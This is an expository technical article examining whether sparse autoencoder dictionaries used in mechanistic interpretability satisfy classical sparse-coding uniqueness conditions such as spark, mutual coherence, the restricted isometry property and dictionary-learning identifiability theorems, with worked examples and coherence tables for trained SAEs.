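# Do sparse autoencoder dictionaries satisfy the classical conditions for a unique sparse representation?

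## What does a sparse autoencoder assume, and what would it mean for its answer to be unique?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list, and researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing a person can name. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithms a trained network runs. Their mathematics comes from sparse coding and compressed sensing, two older fields that study when a signal can be written as such a sum in only one way. Since 2024, researchers have asked whether trained SAEs meet those fields' conditions for uniqueness.

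The snapshots are activation vectors. When a language model processes a token (a word or a piece of one), each layer produces a list of N numbers; in Pythia-160M, a small open model, N is 768. Most of these numbers, or neurons, do not have a meaning of their own. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

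The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has dimensions and gives each feature a direction that spans many neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Sharing dimensions causes interference, since an active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but features that are rarely active seldom interfere with one another. A high-dimensional space can hold many features with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially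 with N.

The definition of a "feature" is less settled than this picture suggests. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and worked with the last, which defines a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

### Encoder, sparsifying step, decoder

An SAE has one hidden layer of F units, called latents, with F usually several times N or far more. The encoder subtracts a bias b from the activation x, multiplies the result by a matrix and applies a sparsifying function σ that sets most of the entries to zero. What remains is the code z. The decoder multiplies z by the dictionary D, a matrix with N rows and F columns, and adds the bias back:

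z = σ(W(x − b) + c), x̂ = Dz + b

Each column of D is the decoder direction of one latent. Training adjusts all the parameters to reduce the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². The variants differ mainly in σ and in how they enforce sparsity.

Bricken and colleagues used a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and added to the loss an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the activation values. This penalty makes every active latent too small. For example, if a single latent with a unit-length direction should take the value a, minimising (a − z)² + λz over its actual value z gives z = a − λ/2.

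The TopK SAE drops the sparsity penalty and instead keeps the k largest latent values for each input, setting the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scaled this method to 16 million latents on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. A fixed k gives simple and complicated tokens the same number of active latents. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) therefore applies the limit to a whole batch during training, so that some inputs can have more active latents than others.

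In the JumpReLU SAE, each latent has a learned threshold. Values below it become zero, and values above it pass unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) combine this with a penalty on the number of active latents (the L0 count) instead of their size, which avoids the shrinkage. The count does not change when a threshold moves slightly, so it provides no gradient for training. They instead estimate the gradient of the average loss.

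Only the TopK SAE guarantees at most k active latents on every input. In the other designs, sparsity holds only on average, so a uniqueness theorem for codes with at most k active entries applies only to inputs that meet that limit.

### Why the equation has too many solutions

With the bias subtracted from x, every variant shares one model:

x = Dz + e

Here e is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If D is known and e is zero, the code has F unknowns constrained by N equations. When F is greater than N, there are at least F − N independent directions v for which Dv = 0, and adding any such v to a code does not change the reconstruction. An SAE with 4,096 latents on the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M has at least 3,328 of these directions, so the activation does not determine the code without a further assumption.

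A sparse autoencoder also assumes sparsity. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. In the example, the six corresponding directions are assumed to be perpendicular and of unit length, and the activation for a blue square is the blue direction plus the square direction. A dictionary could have nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape. The "blue square" latent alone would then reproduce the activation, but so would "blue circle" plus "red square" minus "red circle", because the red and circle directions cancel. If at most one latent may be active, only the "blue square" code is allowed.

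Whether a limit on active latents guarantees a unique code depends on how tight the limit is and on the geometry of D. The classical uniqueness theorems state how the two trade off. In practice the error e is never zero, so the question becomes whether all sparse codes with a small error lie close together.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

"The SAE's features are unique" can mean any of the following.

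1. For a given dictionary, each activation has only one sufficiently sparse code.
2. Only one dictionary of the given size yields sufficiently sparse codes for all the data.
3. Training arrives at the same dictionary on every run.
4. The dictionary that training finds is the one that the network itself uses.

An encoder returns one code for each input, but other codes may fit the input just as well. Suppose that the network sees a blue square and a red circle together and represents the pair by adding the directions for blue, square, red and circle. With the nine-latent dictionary, "blue square" plus "red circle" gives exactly this activation, and so does "blue circle" plus "red square". Each code has two active latents. The encoder will output only one of them, which will suggest a particular pairing of color and shape even though the activation doesn't specify one. Nelson, Karaletsos and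 Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, any continuous k-sparse encoder that uses every latent has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different latents on a non-negligible share of inputs. Two SAEs with the same dictionary D could therefore produce different codes z for the same input.

A dictionary can be unique only for particular data and a particular choice of F and k. Suppose the data contain single coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and shape, reconstruct them perfectly with two active at a time, and nine latents, one for each combination, do so with one active. The activations fit both dictionaries equally well, so the choice between them depends on the experimenter's settings. In the extreme case, Gao and colleagues note, an infinitely wide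 SAE with k = 1 can reconstruct everything by placing latents densely throughout the space, while having no structure. The data can also be too limited to determine a unique dictionary. If everything blue were square, more such data wouldn't separate the two properties, which is why the conditions that Nelson and colleagues place on the data exclude pairs of latents that always occur together.

Training runs can disagree even if the loss has one best dictionary, because training may not reach it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report substantial disagreement between random seeds and attribute it to the loss function, which is nonconvex and has many local optima. Conversely, runs that share an initialisation scheme and an optimiser might repeatedly settle on the same dictionary even though others fit equally well. Seed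 agreement is therefore evidence for a unique dictionary, but a common bias in training could also produce it.

Nelson and colleagues call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent trainings on unlimited data yield dictionaries and codes that match within small tolerances, up to the order and sign of the latents. This is statistical identifiability, which *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes from structural identifiability, the recovery of the factors that generated the data. Researchers can measure statistical identifiability on a real model even though nobody knows the true factors.

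The remaining claim is that the dictionary is the network's own. In the coloured-shape example, this depends on what the next layer does. If later weights pick out blue regardless of shape, then colour is a variable in the computation and "blue square" is an artefact of the SAE. The activations are the same whether or not the later weights do this, so an SAE trained only to reconstruct them cannot distinguish the two cases. Bricken and colleagues point out that their training doesn't use a direction's downstream effects, so those effects can serve as an independent check. They also worried that stronger sparse-coding algorithms might recover features from the activations that the model itself cannot access, which was one of their reasons for preferring the weaker SAE. They said they were agnostic about whether features are what a network is made of or only a convenient description after the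 fact.

Even a successful intervention does not show that the model normally uses the direction being edited. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), recounts a case from Makelov and colleagues in which editing an activation along one direction changed the model's answer as intended. The direction combined a component that tracked the concept but had no connection to the output with another that affected the output but was normally inactive. The edit worked by activating a pathway that the model had not been using. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly note that finding a feature again in repeated runs does not validate its meaning.

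A safer inference is that if two runs produce different dictionaries, they cannot both be the full and correct inventory of the network's features. Each could still hold a different part of a larger inventory, so disagreement alone does not show that no such inventory exists.

### Which differences do not count

Any comparison of dictionaries has to ignore the order of the latents, which is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose illustrate this by shuffling the rows of an encoder and rearranging the decoder's columns to match. The weights look quite different, but the function and the features are the same. An SAE with F latents has F! possible orderings.

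Scale is arbitrary in a similar way. We can double a decoder direction and halve the activation of its latent without changing their product. In symbols, if P is a permutation matrix and Λ is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on the diagonal, then the dictionary DPΛ with the code Λ⁻¹Pᵀz gives the same Dz. Unless it is constrained, this freedom defeats the L1 penalty, because training could shrink every activation towards zero and lengthen the decoder directions to compensate. The standard fix is to hold each decoder direction at unit length; *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for the model Llama-3.1-8B, resets the lengths after every training batch. In a TopK SAE, the freedom applies only to the product Dz, because doubling one latent's activation can change which latents rank among the k largest, and so change the code.

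Unit length still permits a change of sign, because −d with activation −z contributes the same as d with z. Requiring nonnegative codes prevents this. A ReLU or JumpReLU never outputs a negative number, and Gao and colleagues add a ReLU to their TopK encoder for the same purpose, although the k largest values are almost always positive anyway. With unit lengths and nonnegative codes, the only freedom left is to reorder the latents. However, if a network uses both d and −d, the autoencoder needs two latents to represent them. Nelson and colleagues cite findings that trained dictionaries often contain pairs of roughly opposite directions.

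Common definitions of agreement are looser than this. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) counts two dictionaries as equivalent if their directions match up to order and any nonzero scale factor, positive or negative, and measures agreement by the absolute value of the cosine similarity. This is right for classical dictionary learning, where codes may be negative, but in a nonnegative SAE it can pair a latent with one pointing in the opposite direction, which fires on different inputs.

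### What "canonical" adds to "unique"

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A complete set includes every feature the network represents, and an atomic set contains no feature that breaks down into smaller ones. Elhage and colleagues had earlier expressed the underlying intuition that "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two.

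If the training data contain no triangles, a dictionary can be the only one that fits and still lack a latent for them. A unique dictionary can also consist of composites. In the coloured-shape example with F = 9, k = 1 and the bias held at zero, the nine combinations are the only dictionary that reconstructs every single shape perfectly, though each latent can be split into a colour and a shape. Sparsity favours such composites. A blue square uses two active latents in the six-latent dictionary but one in the nine-latent dictionary, and the L1 penalty falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41. An SAE with room for the combinations therefore has a lower loss if it learns them. Because the sparsest description need not be the one with the simplest parts, no theorem about unique sparse codes can establish a canonical basis on its own.

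### What rests on uniqueness

One problem with non-uniqueness is wasted work. Song and colleagues observe that if each run yields different latents, researchers have to find, label and interpret them again each time, and a circuit described in terms of one SAE may have no counterpart in the next.

Non-uniqueness is a bigger problem for monitoring and editing. An edit that changes a code from z to z′ and keeps the reconstruction error in place turns the activation x into x + D(z′ − z), so its effect depends on both the dictionary and the code. In the example of the blue square and the red circle, under one of the two perfect codes, a monitor on the "blue square" latent raises an alarm, and setting that latent to zero removes the square. Under the other code, the latent is already zero, so the monitor raises no alarm and the edit has no effect. Nelson and colleagues accordingly call identifiability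 a "bare minimum" for uses such as steering and oversight. More ambitious safety goals depend on it even more. Paulo and Belrose trace the hope of listing all of a model's features, and so of verifying that it will never lie, to the assumption that one objective decomposition exists.

Not every use of an SAE requires a unique answer. Leask and colleagues think that SAEs may remain useful without canonical units, and recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. That seems right for steering, where one can test the change in behaviour directly and the existence of another equally good dictionary does no harm. But an inactive latent shows that a model is not representing something only if the code is unique and the dictionary is both complete and the one the network itself uses.

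## Which classical conditions guarantee a unique sparse representation?

If two different codes have the same reconstruction, their difference v satisfies Dv = 0. The columns of D that correspond to the nonzero entries of v are then linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero. The spark of D is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns. A dictionary with two parallel columns, for example, has spark 2. Any N + 1 vectors in N dimensions are linearly dependent, so a dictionary with N rows and more than N columns has a spark of at most N + 1.

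### The spark theorem

Every activation has at most one code with k or fewer active latents if and only if spark(D) > 2k.

Suppose first that spark(D) > 2k, and that z and z′ each have at most k active latents and satisfy Dz = Dz′. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries. If it were nonzero, 2k or fewer columns of D would be linearly dependent, which contradicts spark(D) > 2k. So z = z′.

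Suppose spark(D) ≤ 2k. Then there is a nonzero vector v with at most 2k nonzero entries and Dv = 0. We can split those entries into two groups of at most k, putting the first group into z and the second, with signs reversed, into z′. Then v = z − z′, so Dz = Dz′, and two different k-sparse codes reconstruct the same activation.

In *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) point out a practical consequence of the first half. Anyone who finds a code with fewer than spark(D)/2 active latents knows, without searching further, that no other code is as sparse.

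For an example, take four directions in three dimensions. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the three coordinate axes and let d₄ = (1, 1, −1)/√3. Any three of them are independent, so the spark is 4. With one active latent the condition holds, since 4 > 2, and indeed no two of the directions are parallel. With two active latents the spark would have to exceed 4, and uniqueness fails:

(1, 1, 0) = d₁ + d₂ = d₃ + √3 d₄

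The two codes have no latent in common. The nine-latent dictionary of coloured shapes also has spark 4, because any three of its directions are linearly independent, but the four used by the two codes for a blue square with a red circle are linearly dependent. Its codes are therefore unique only for k = 1.

A different d₄ wouldn't restore uniqueness for k = 2, because the theorem requires a spark above 4 and four vectors in three dimensions can't have one. In N dimensions, the theorem can cover at most k = N/2, which is 384 active latents for the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M. This limit does not depend on F, since a matrix with independent Gaussian entries has spark N + 1 with probability 1, however many columns it has.

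The theorem describes the worst case. In the example, d₁ and d₂ span one plane, d₃ and d₄ span another, and the two planes meet only in the line through (1, 1, 0). An activation a·d₁ + b·d₂ with a and b nonzero and unequal therefore has only one two-latent code. More generally, if every set of k + 1 directions is linearly independent, exact collisions have probability zero when the activation values come from a continuous distribution. Near-collisions are more common. In the example, d₃ and d₄ reconstruct the activation almost perfectly when a and b are almost equal.

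SAE codes are nonnegative, and for nonnegative codes the spark condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose that d₄ is (1, 1, 1)/√3 instead. The spark is still 4, and (1, 1, 0) now equals √3 d₄ − d₃, but an SAE cannot output the negative activation that this code requires. Up to scaling, the only linear dependence among the four directions is d₁ + d₂ + d₃ − √3 d₄ = 0, which has three weights of one sign. The difference between two nonnegative two-latent codes has at most two weights of each sign, so no two such codes can produce the same vector. In general, nonnegative codes with k active latents are unique exactly when no linear dependence among the directions has at most k positive and at most k negative weights.

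### Coherence, a test that is cheap to run

Checking the spark directly means examining every set of 2k columns. For k = 5 and 4,096 latents, there are more than 10²⁹ such sets. A method that is fast for every matrix is unlikely to exist, because computing the spark is NP-hard, as Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012) prove in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*. They convert a graph into a matrix with one column per edge, so that the size of the smallest dependent set of columns determines whether the graph contains a clique of a given size (a group of vertices that are all joined to one another). A fast algorithm for the spark would therefore also solve the clique problem quickly, which nobody knows how to do. Even deciding whether a matrix has the largest possible spark is hard. Refuting the condition can be much easier, since it takes only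 one dependent set of 2k or fewer columns, and the dependence is quick to verify.

The usual substitute is the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different decoder directions. For 4,096 latents this takes about 8.4 million cosines. Codes with k active latents are unique if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

To see why, suppose that p unit-length directions are dependent, so that c₁d₁ + … + cₚdₚ = 0, and number them so that c₁ is the largest weight in absolute value. Taking the inner product with d₁ gives c₁ = −(c₂⟨d₂, d₁⟩ + … + cₚ⟨dₚ, d₁⟩). Each of the p − 1 terms on the right is at most μ|c₁| in absolute value, so |c₁| ≤ (p − 1)μ|c₁|, which gives p ≥ 1 + 1/μ. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and any k below half of that satisfies the condition of the spark theorem.

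The four-direction example has μ = 1/√3, or about 0.58, and the coloured-shape dictionary has μ = 1/2, because "blue square" and "blue circle" share one of their two components. In both cases the test guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives a looser condition for uniqueness, μ(k − 1) < 1, which omits the factor of two in the test's formula. That condition ensures only that any k directions are linearly independent, and the coloured shapes satisfy it at k = 2 even though two different codes produce the same vector.

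Bruckstein and colleagues prove that, under the same coherence condition on k, two practical algorithms find the unique code. Orthogonal matching pursuit adds one latent at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the remaining error, and basis pursuit finds the exact reconstruction with the smallest sum of absolute activations. A standard SAE encoder uses neither algorithm, so these theorems do not guarantee that it finds the code, even when the code is unique.

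#### How low coherence can go

A dictionary with more directions than dimensions cannot have arbitrarily small coherence. The Welch bound gives the minimum:

μ ≥ √((F − N)/(N(F − 1)))

The proof uses the F × F matrix G = DᵀD of inner products between the columns of D. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to F. At most N of them are nonzero, so the sum of their squares is at least F²/N. That sum equals the sum of the squared entries of G, which is at most F + F(F − 1)μ². Combining the two inequalities gives the bound.

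With N = 768 and F = 4,096, the Welch lower bound on coherence is about 0.033. Even an ideal dictionary that attained this bound would pass the coherence test only up to k = 15, whereas the spark theorem could in principle guarantee uniqueness up to k = 384. As F grows, the Welch bound approaches 1/√N, so the coherence test can guarantee uniqueness for only about √N/2 active latents. Bajwa, Calderbank and Mixon (2011), in *Two are better than one*, note that no dictionary can attain the Welch bound once F exceeds N², and derive a stronger bound.

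The test also depends entirely on the most similar pair of directions. If one pair has an absolute cosine of 1/3 or more, the test can guarantee uniqueness only for k = 1, however well separated the other directions are. A somewhat sharper version replaces (p − 1)μ with the largest sum of p − 1 absolute cosines between one direction and others. This version still takes little computation, and a single similar pair affects it less.

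Failing the coherence test is therefore weak evidence against uniqueness. Bruckstein and colleagues illustrate this with a random Gaussian matrix of 100 rows and 200 columns. Its spark is 101, so every code with up to 50 nonzero entries is unique, but its coherence of 0.424 guarantees uniqueness only for codes with one nonzero entry. In simulations with 100 trials at each sparsity level, both pursuit algorithms recovered codes with up to 26 nonzero entries.

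### What the restricted isometry property adds

All of this assumes exact reconstruction. When there is an error, a large spark no longer guarantees that codes are even close to unique. For example, two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.999 are linearly independent but only 0.045 apart. If the allowed error is 5% of the activation's length, an encoder can use either one in place of the other.

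The restricted isometry property (RIP) measures how far a dictionary is from this situation. D satisfies it at order k with constant δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most k active latents. The smallest δ that works is written δₖ. For unit-length directions δ₂ equals the coherence μ, and larger orders take account of groups of directions as well as pairs.

Suppose that z and z′ are both k-sparse and both reconstruct x to within an error of ε. Then D(z − z′) has length at most 2ε. Since z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, the left half of the RIP at order 2k gives

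‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ₂ₖ)

provided that δ₂ₖ < 1. If δ₂ₖ = 0.5, the codes differ by at most 2.8ε, and if δ₂ₖ = 0.99, by at most 20ε. This bound also constrains which latents are active. Any latent whose activation exceeds it in one code must be active in the other, though weaker latents may appear in only one of them. Bruckstein and colleagues prove a version with (2k − 1)μ in place of δ₂ₖ, so low coherence provides stability too, but only for much smaller k.

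For uniqueness alone, the RIP guarantees nothing beyond what the spark condition does. Tillmann and Pfetsch point out that uniqueness depends only on the RIP's lower bound, which holds at order 2k for some constant below 1 exactly when the spark exceeds 2k. If the RIP constant meets the stricter condition δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1, basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse code.

RIP guarantees allow more nonzero entries than coherence guarantees do, up to order N/log F rather than √N, according to Bajwa and colleagues. But the matrices known to reach the higher level are mostly random, and a trained decoder is not. Tillmann and Pfetsch and, independently, *Certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2012) prove that verifying the RIP for a given order and constant is NP-hard, so there is no practical general way to check a given decoder.

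Bajwa and colleagues offer a compromise that is easy to compute. They use both the worst-case coherence and an average coherence, which is the largest absolute value of any direction's mean cosine with all the others. If both are small enough, D nearly preserves the length of a sparse code for most choices of which latents are active, with up to order N/log F of them active. However, their main condition requires μ ≤ 1/(164 log F), or about 0.0007 for 4,096 latents, and the Welch bound rules out a coherence that low in 768 dimensions. The theorem as stated therefore covers no dictionary of that shape, though they say that the constant 164 is far from optimal.

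### When the dictionary itself is unknown

An SAE has to learn D along with the codes, so the representation is unique only if the data also determine D. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) constructs nine points in three dimensions that lie on the three planes spanned by pairs of directions from one dictionary, and also on the three planes of a second dictionary. Each dictionary has three independent directions, so every point has exactly one code in each, but the points do not determine which dictionary is correct. The example refutes an earlier published theorem that three suitable points per plane are enough to determine the dictionary.

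*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves a uniqueness result for samples xᵢ = Dzᵢ, where D has F columns and spark greater than 2k and each zᵢ is k-sparse. If the samples are sufficiently varied, any other dictionary of F columns that reconstructs all of them exactly with k-sparse codes must equal D up to the order and scale of its columns, and its codes must match the zᵢ up to the corresponding changes. The other dictionary need not satisfy the spark condition, which an earlier theorem by Aharon and colleagues had required.

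The case k = 1 shows why this works. If the data include one sample along each of the F directions of D, a competing dictionary with one active latent per sample must have a column parallel to each direction. No two directions of D are parallel, so these columns are distinct and make up all F columns of the competitor. The competitor is therefore D with its columns reordered and rescaled.

For larger k, the argument uses subspaces. Let C(F, k) be the number of ways to choose k latents out of F. If k·C(F, k) samples share one support in D, at least k of them must also share a support in the competing dictionary, because it has only C(F, k) supports. If the samples are in general position (any k of them are linearly independent), those k samples span the whole subspace belonging to the support, so both dictionaries must contain that subspace. Repeating this for every support matches all the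 subspaces, and a combinatorial lemma recovers the individual directions from how the subspaces intersect.

This construction takes k·C(F, k)² samples. If the activation values are random, k + 1 samples from each support are enough with probability 1, or (k + 1)·C(F, k) in total. For F = 6 and k = 2, the counts are 450 and 45. For F = 100 and k = 5, the smaller count is already about 450 million. Cohen and Gillis show that far fewer samples are enough when D has no more columns than rows, and that the number needed is proportional to F if a fixed proportion of each code is zero. SAE dictionaries usually have more columns than rows, so this result usually does not apply to them.

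These counts are sufficient, but fewer samples may be enough. The theorem also assumes an exact k-sparse reconstruction of the data. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on 100,000 synthetic samples made from 100 random directions in 80 dimensions, with k = 5. Such directions satisfy the spark condition with probability 1. After matching, the directions of a standard TopK SAE had a mean cosine similarity of 0.48 with the true ones, while a variant that learns its latents in a fixed order reached 0.81. Neither SAE reconstructed the data exactly, so the theorem does not apply to either, and the difference between them comes from the training method.

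### Noise, surplus latents and partial failure of spark

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) relaxes several of these assumptions. Suppose that D and a competing dictionary of the same size, each with k-sparse codes, give reconstructions that differ by at most ε on every sample. If ε is small enough, each direction of D matches a direction in the other dictionary to within Cε, after reordering and rescaling, where the constant C depends on D and the codes. However, the ε bound must hold for every sample, whereas SAE training reduces an average error.

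The data no longer need to contain every combination of latents. It is enough to have a family of supports in which each latent belongs to exactly r supports and is the only latent those r supports share. Arranging the latents in a circle and taking every run of k neighbours gives one such family, with F supports instead of C(F, k). Each support still needs more than (k − 1)·C(F, k) samples, so the total is at least F(k − 1)·C(F, k) + F, or 96 samples when F = 6 and k = 2. For fixed k, the total grows polynomially with F, but it is very large even for moderate k.

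If the learned dictionary has F′ columns and the true one has only F, at least F − (r − 1)(F′ − F) of the true directions still appear in the learned dictionary, provided that F′(r − 1) < Fr. For 100 true directions and r = 5, the theorem guarantees at least 60 of them when the learned dictionary has 110 columns, and none when it has 125. A dictionary with fewer than F columns cannot fit the data to the required accuracy.

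Recovering the dictionary also doesn't require the spark condition to hold for all sets of 2k directions. The directions need to be independent only within the union of any two supports in the family. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example in five dimensions with k = 2, using the five coordinate axes and a sixth direction, e₁ + e₃ + e₅. The spark is 4 because directions 1, 3, 5 and 6 are dependent, so some two-latent codes are not unique. But if the six directions are arranged in order around a circle and the data contain only neighbouring pairs, no two pairs together make up that set of four, and the data still determine the dictionary. Determining the codes to within a similar error also requires the recovered directions to satisfy the spark condition.

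Another theorem drops the fixed limit k and instead requires the average number of active latents to be as small as possible while meeting the required accuracy on every sample. It gives the same guarantees but needs more samples. This setup is closer to SAEs that control sparsity only on average, although those SAEs trade sparsity against error instead of fixing a maximum error.

Garfinkle and Hillar also prove that, given enough samples and N at least 2k, almost every dictionary and set of codes drawn from continuous probability distributions satisfies their conditions. Training could still produce one of the exceptions, or a dictionary so close to one that C is too large for the bound to be useful.

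The table lists what each condition requires and provides.

| Condition | Assumes | Guarantees | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| spark(D) > 2k | Known D, exact reconstruction | One k-sparse code per activation; also necessary if codes may be negative | NP-hard |
| k < (1 + 1/μ)/2 | Known D with unit-length columns | Unique codes, which pursuit algorithms find; stability under small errors | F(F − 1)/2 cosines |
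| RIP at order 2k with δ₂ₖ < 1 | Known D, error of at most ε | Any two k-sparse codes lie within 2ε/√(1 − δ₂ₖ) of each other | NP-hard |
| Hillar–Sommer theorem | Unknown D of known size, spark(D) > 2k, exact reconstruction, (k + 1)·C(F, k) random samples covering all supports | D and the codes are unique up to order and scale | NP-hard because of the spark; the samples must also cover every support |
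| Garfinkle–Hillar theorem | Unknown D, independence across pairs of supports in a suitable family, a small error on every sample, more than (k − 1)·C(F, k) samples per support | Directions unique to within Cε; only some of them if the learned dictionary is too large | No efficient general procedure known |

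## How coherent are the decoders that sparse autoencoders learn?

Checking the spark or the RIP of a trained decoder is impractical, which leaves the coherence test. The Welch bound limits the k that this test can certify for a decoder of a given shape, however it is trained.

The table does this for six SAEs. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) trained the first four in *AbsTopK*, with 16 latents per activation dimension and k set to about a tenth of the dimension. The fifth is from Gemma Scope, an open collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) examined this SAE's decoder in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, fine-tuned the sixth.

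| Model | SAE | N | F | Lowest possible μ | Largest k the test could certify | k used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Zhu and colleagues | 512 | 8,192 | 0.043 | 12 | 51 |
| GPT-2 small | Zhu and colleagues | 768 | 12,288 | 0.035 | 14 | 76 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Zhu and colleagues | 2,304 | 36,864 | 0.020 | 25 | 230 |
| Qwen3-4B | Zhu and colleagues | 2,560 | 40,960 | 0.019 | 26 | 256 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 2,304 | 262,144 | 0.021 | 24 | 121 on average |
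| Gemma 2 2B | Miller and colleagues | 2,304 | 65,536 | 0.020 | 24 | 20 |

In the first five rows, k is far above the limit, so these SAEs could not have passed the test whatever directions they had learned. Zhu and colleagues also tried smaller values of k, and k = 10 is within the limit for Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small. The number of latents has little effect on the limit. In 768 dimensions, going from 4,096 latents to 16,384 lowers it only from 15 to 14, so an SAE with k = 40 or k = 64 exceeds the limit at either width.

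Only the last SAE has a k below its limit. But for it to pass the test, every one of its 2.1 billion pairs of directions must have an absolute cosine below 1/39, or about 0.026.

### How a random dictionary does

Random directions have much higher coherence than the Welch bound. The cosine between two random unit vectors in N dimensions is roughly normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√N, which is 0.036 for N = 768. A dictionary of 4,096 such vectors has 8.4 million pairs, and the largest cosine in absolute value is typically about 5.3 standard deviations from zero. The coherence is therefore about 0.19, nearly six times the Welch bound, and the test certifies k = 3. In about one in six draws, the coherence exceeds 0.2 and the test certifies only k = 2.

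A random dictionary of the shape that Miller and colleagues used has a coherence of about 0.13, so the coherence test guarantees unique codes only up to k = 4. With probability 1, however, its codes are unique up to k = 384. A trained decoder could therefore be as well spread out as a random one and still fail the test at any k that people use.

### Measured cosines

Few studies report μ for a trained SAE. Most give an average cosine, or a histogram of each direction's cosine with its nearest neighbour.

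Michaud and colleagues plotted histograms of the cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction and its nearest neighbour, for Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The nearest neighbours were substantially closer than random directions would be, though only a small share were extremely close. In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. The mutual coherence μ of those SAEs is therefore above 0.97, so the coherence test guarantees a unique representation only for k = 1.

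Those extreme pairs may matter less than one would expect from the number. In the one SAE where Michaud and colleagues examined them, the neighbour was always dead, meaning that it did not fire once in more than 250 million tokens. Deleting the dead latents would remove these pairs without changing any reconstruction on that text. The coherence of the remaining latents is unknown, but it must be at least the Welch bound for that many latents, so deletion alone could not lower it enough for k = 121 to pass the test.

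Many of the living partners fire on single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the network represents these characters along a curve or surface, which the SAE had started to cover with closely spaced directions before one of each pair died. They had seen such covering in a small experiment, where SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on points from a circle reduced their loss by dividing the circle among more and more latents. When 24 directions are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.97. A decoder that covers a circle also has a spark of at most 3, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. However, the data in this experiment were unusually favourable to covering. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents early on.

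Michaud and colleagues trained an SAE on Inception-v1, an image classifier, and a larger share of its latents had very close neighbours. This SAE used an L1 penalty, which hardly discourages duplicates. If two latents have the same direction, splitting an activation of 4 into 2 and 2 leaves the L1 penalty at 4 but doubles a penalty on the number of active latents.

Coherence also depends on k, the number of active latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compares SAEs trained with different values of k in toy models with known features. When k is too high or too low, latents mix correlated features and so become more similar to one another. The mean absolute cosine between decoder directions was lowest when k matched the true number of active features. This suggests that some of the coherence in real decoders comes from a poorly chosen k and not from the network. However, a low mean does not imply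 a low μ, because a few duplicates among millions of pairs barely change the mean.

### Duplicates and opposites

A dictionary with two identical or two opposite directions has μ = 1 and spark 2, so the classical theorems guarantee nothing, even for k = 1. The two cases differ for an SAE because its codes are nonnegative.

If dᵢ and dⱼ are identical, an activation of size a on latent i gives the same reconstruction as one of size a on latent j. Both codes are nonnegative and have one active latent, so the sign constraint rules out neither. Deleting one of the copies removes this ambiguity.

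Now suppose that dⱼ = −dᵢ. An activation of a on latent i gives the same reconstruction as −a on latent j, but an SAE cannot output negative activations, so the pair causes no ambiguity when k = 1. When k = 2, there is ambiguity again, because a + t on latent i and t on latent j also reconstruct a·dᵢ for any positive t. In this code, the second latent only cancels part of the first. Such cancellation never occurs in a code with the fewest possible active latents or the smallest possible sum of activations.

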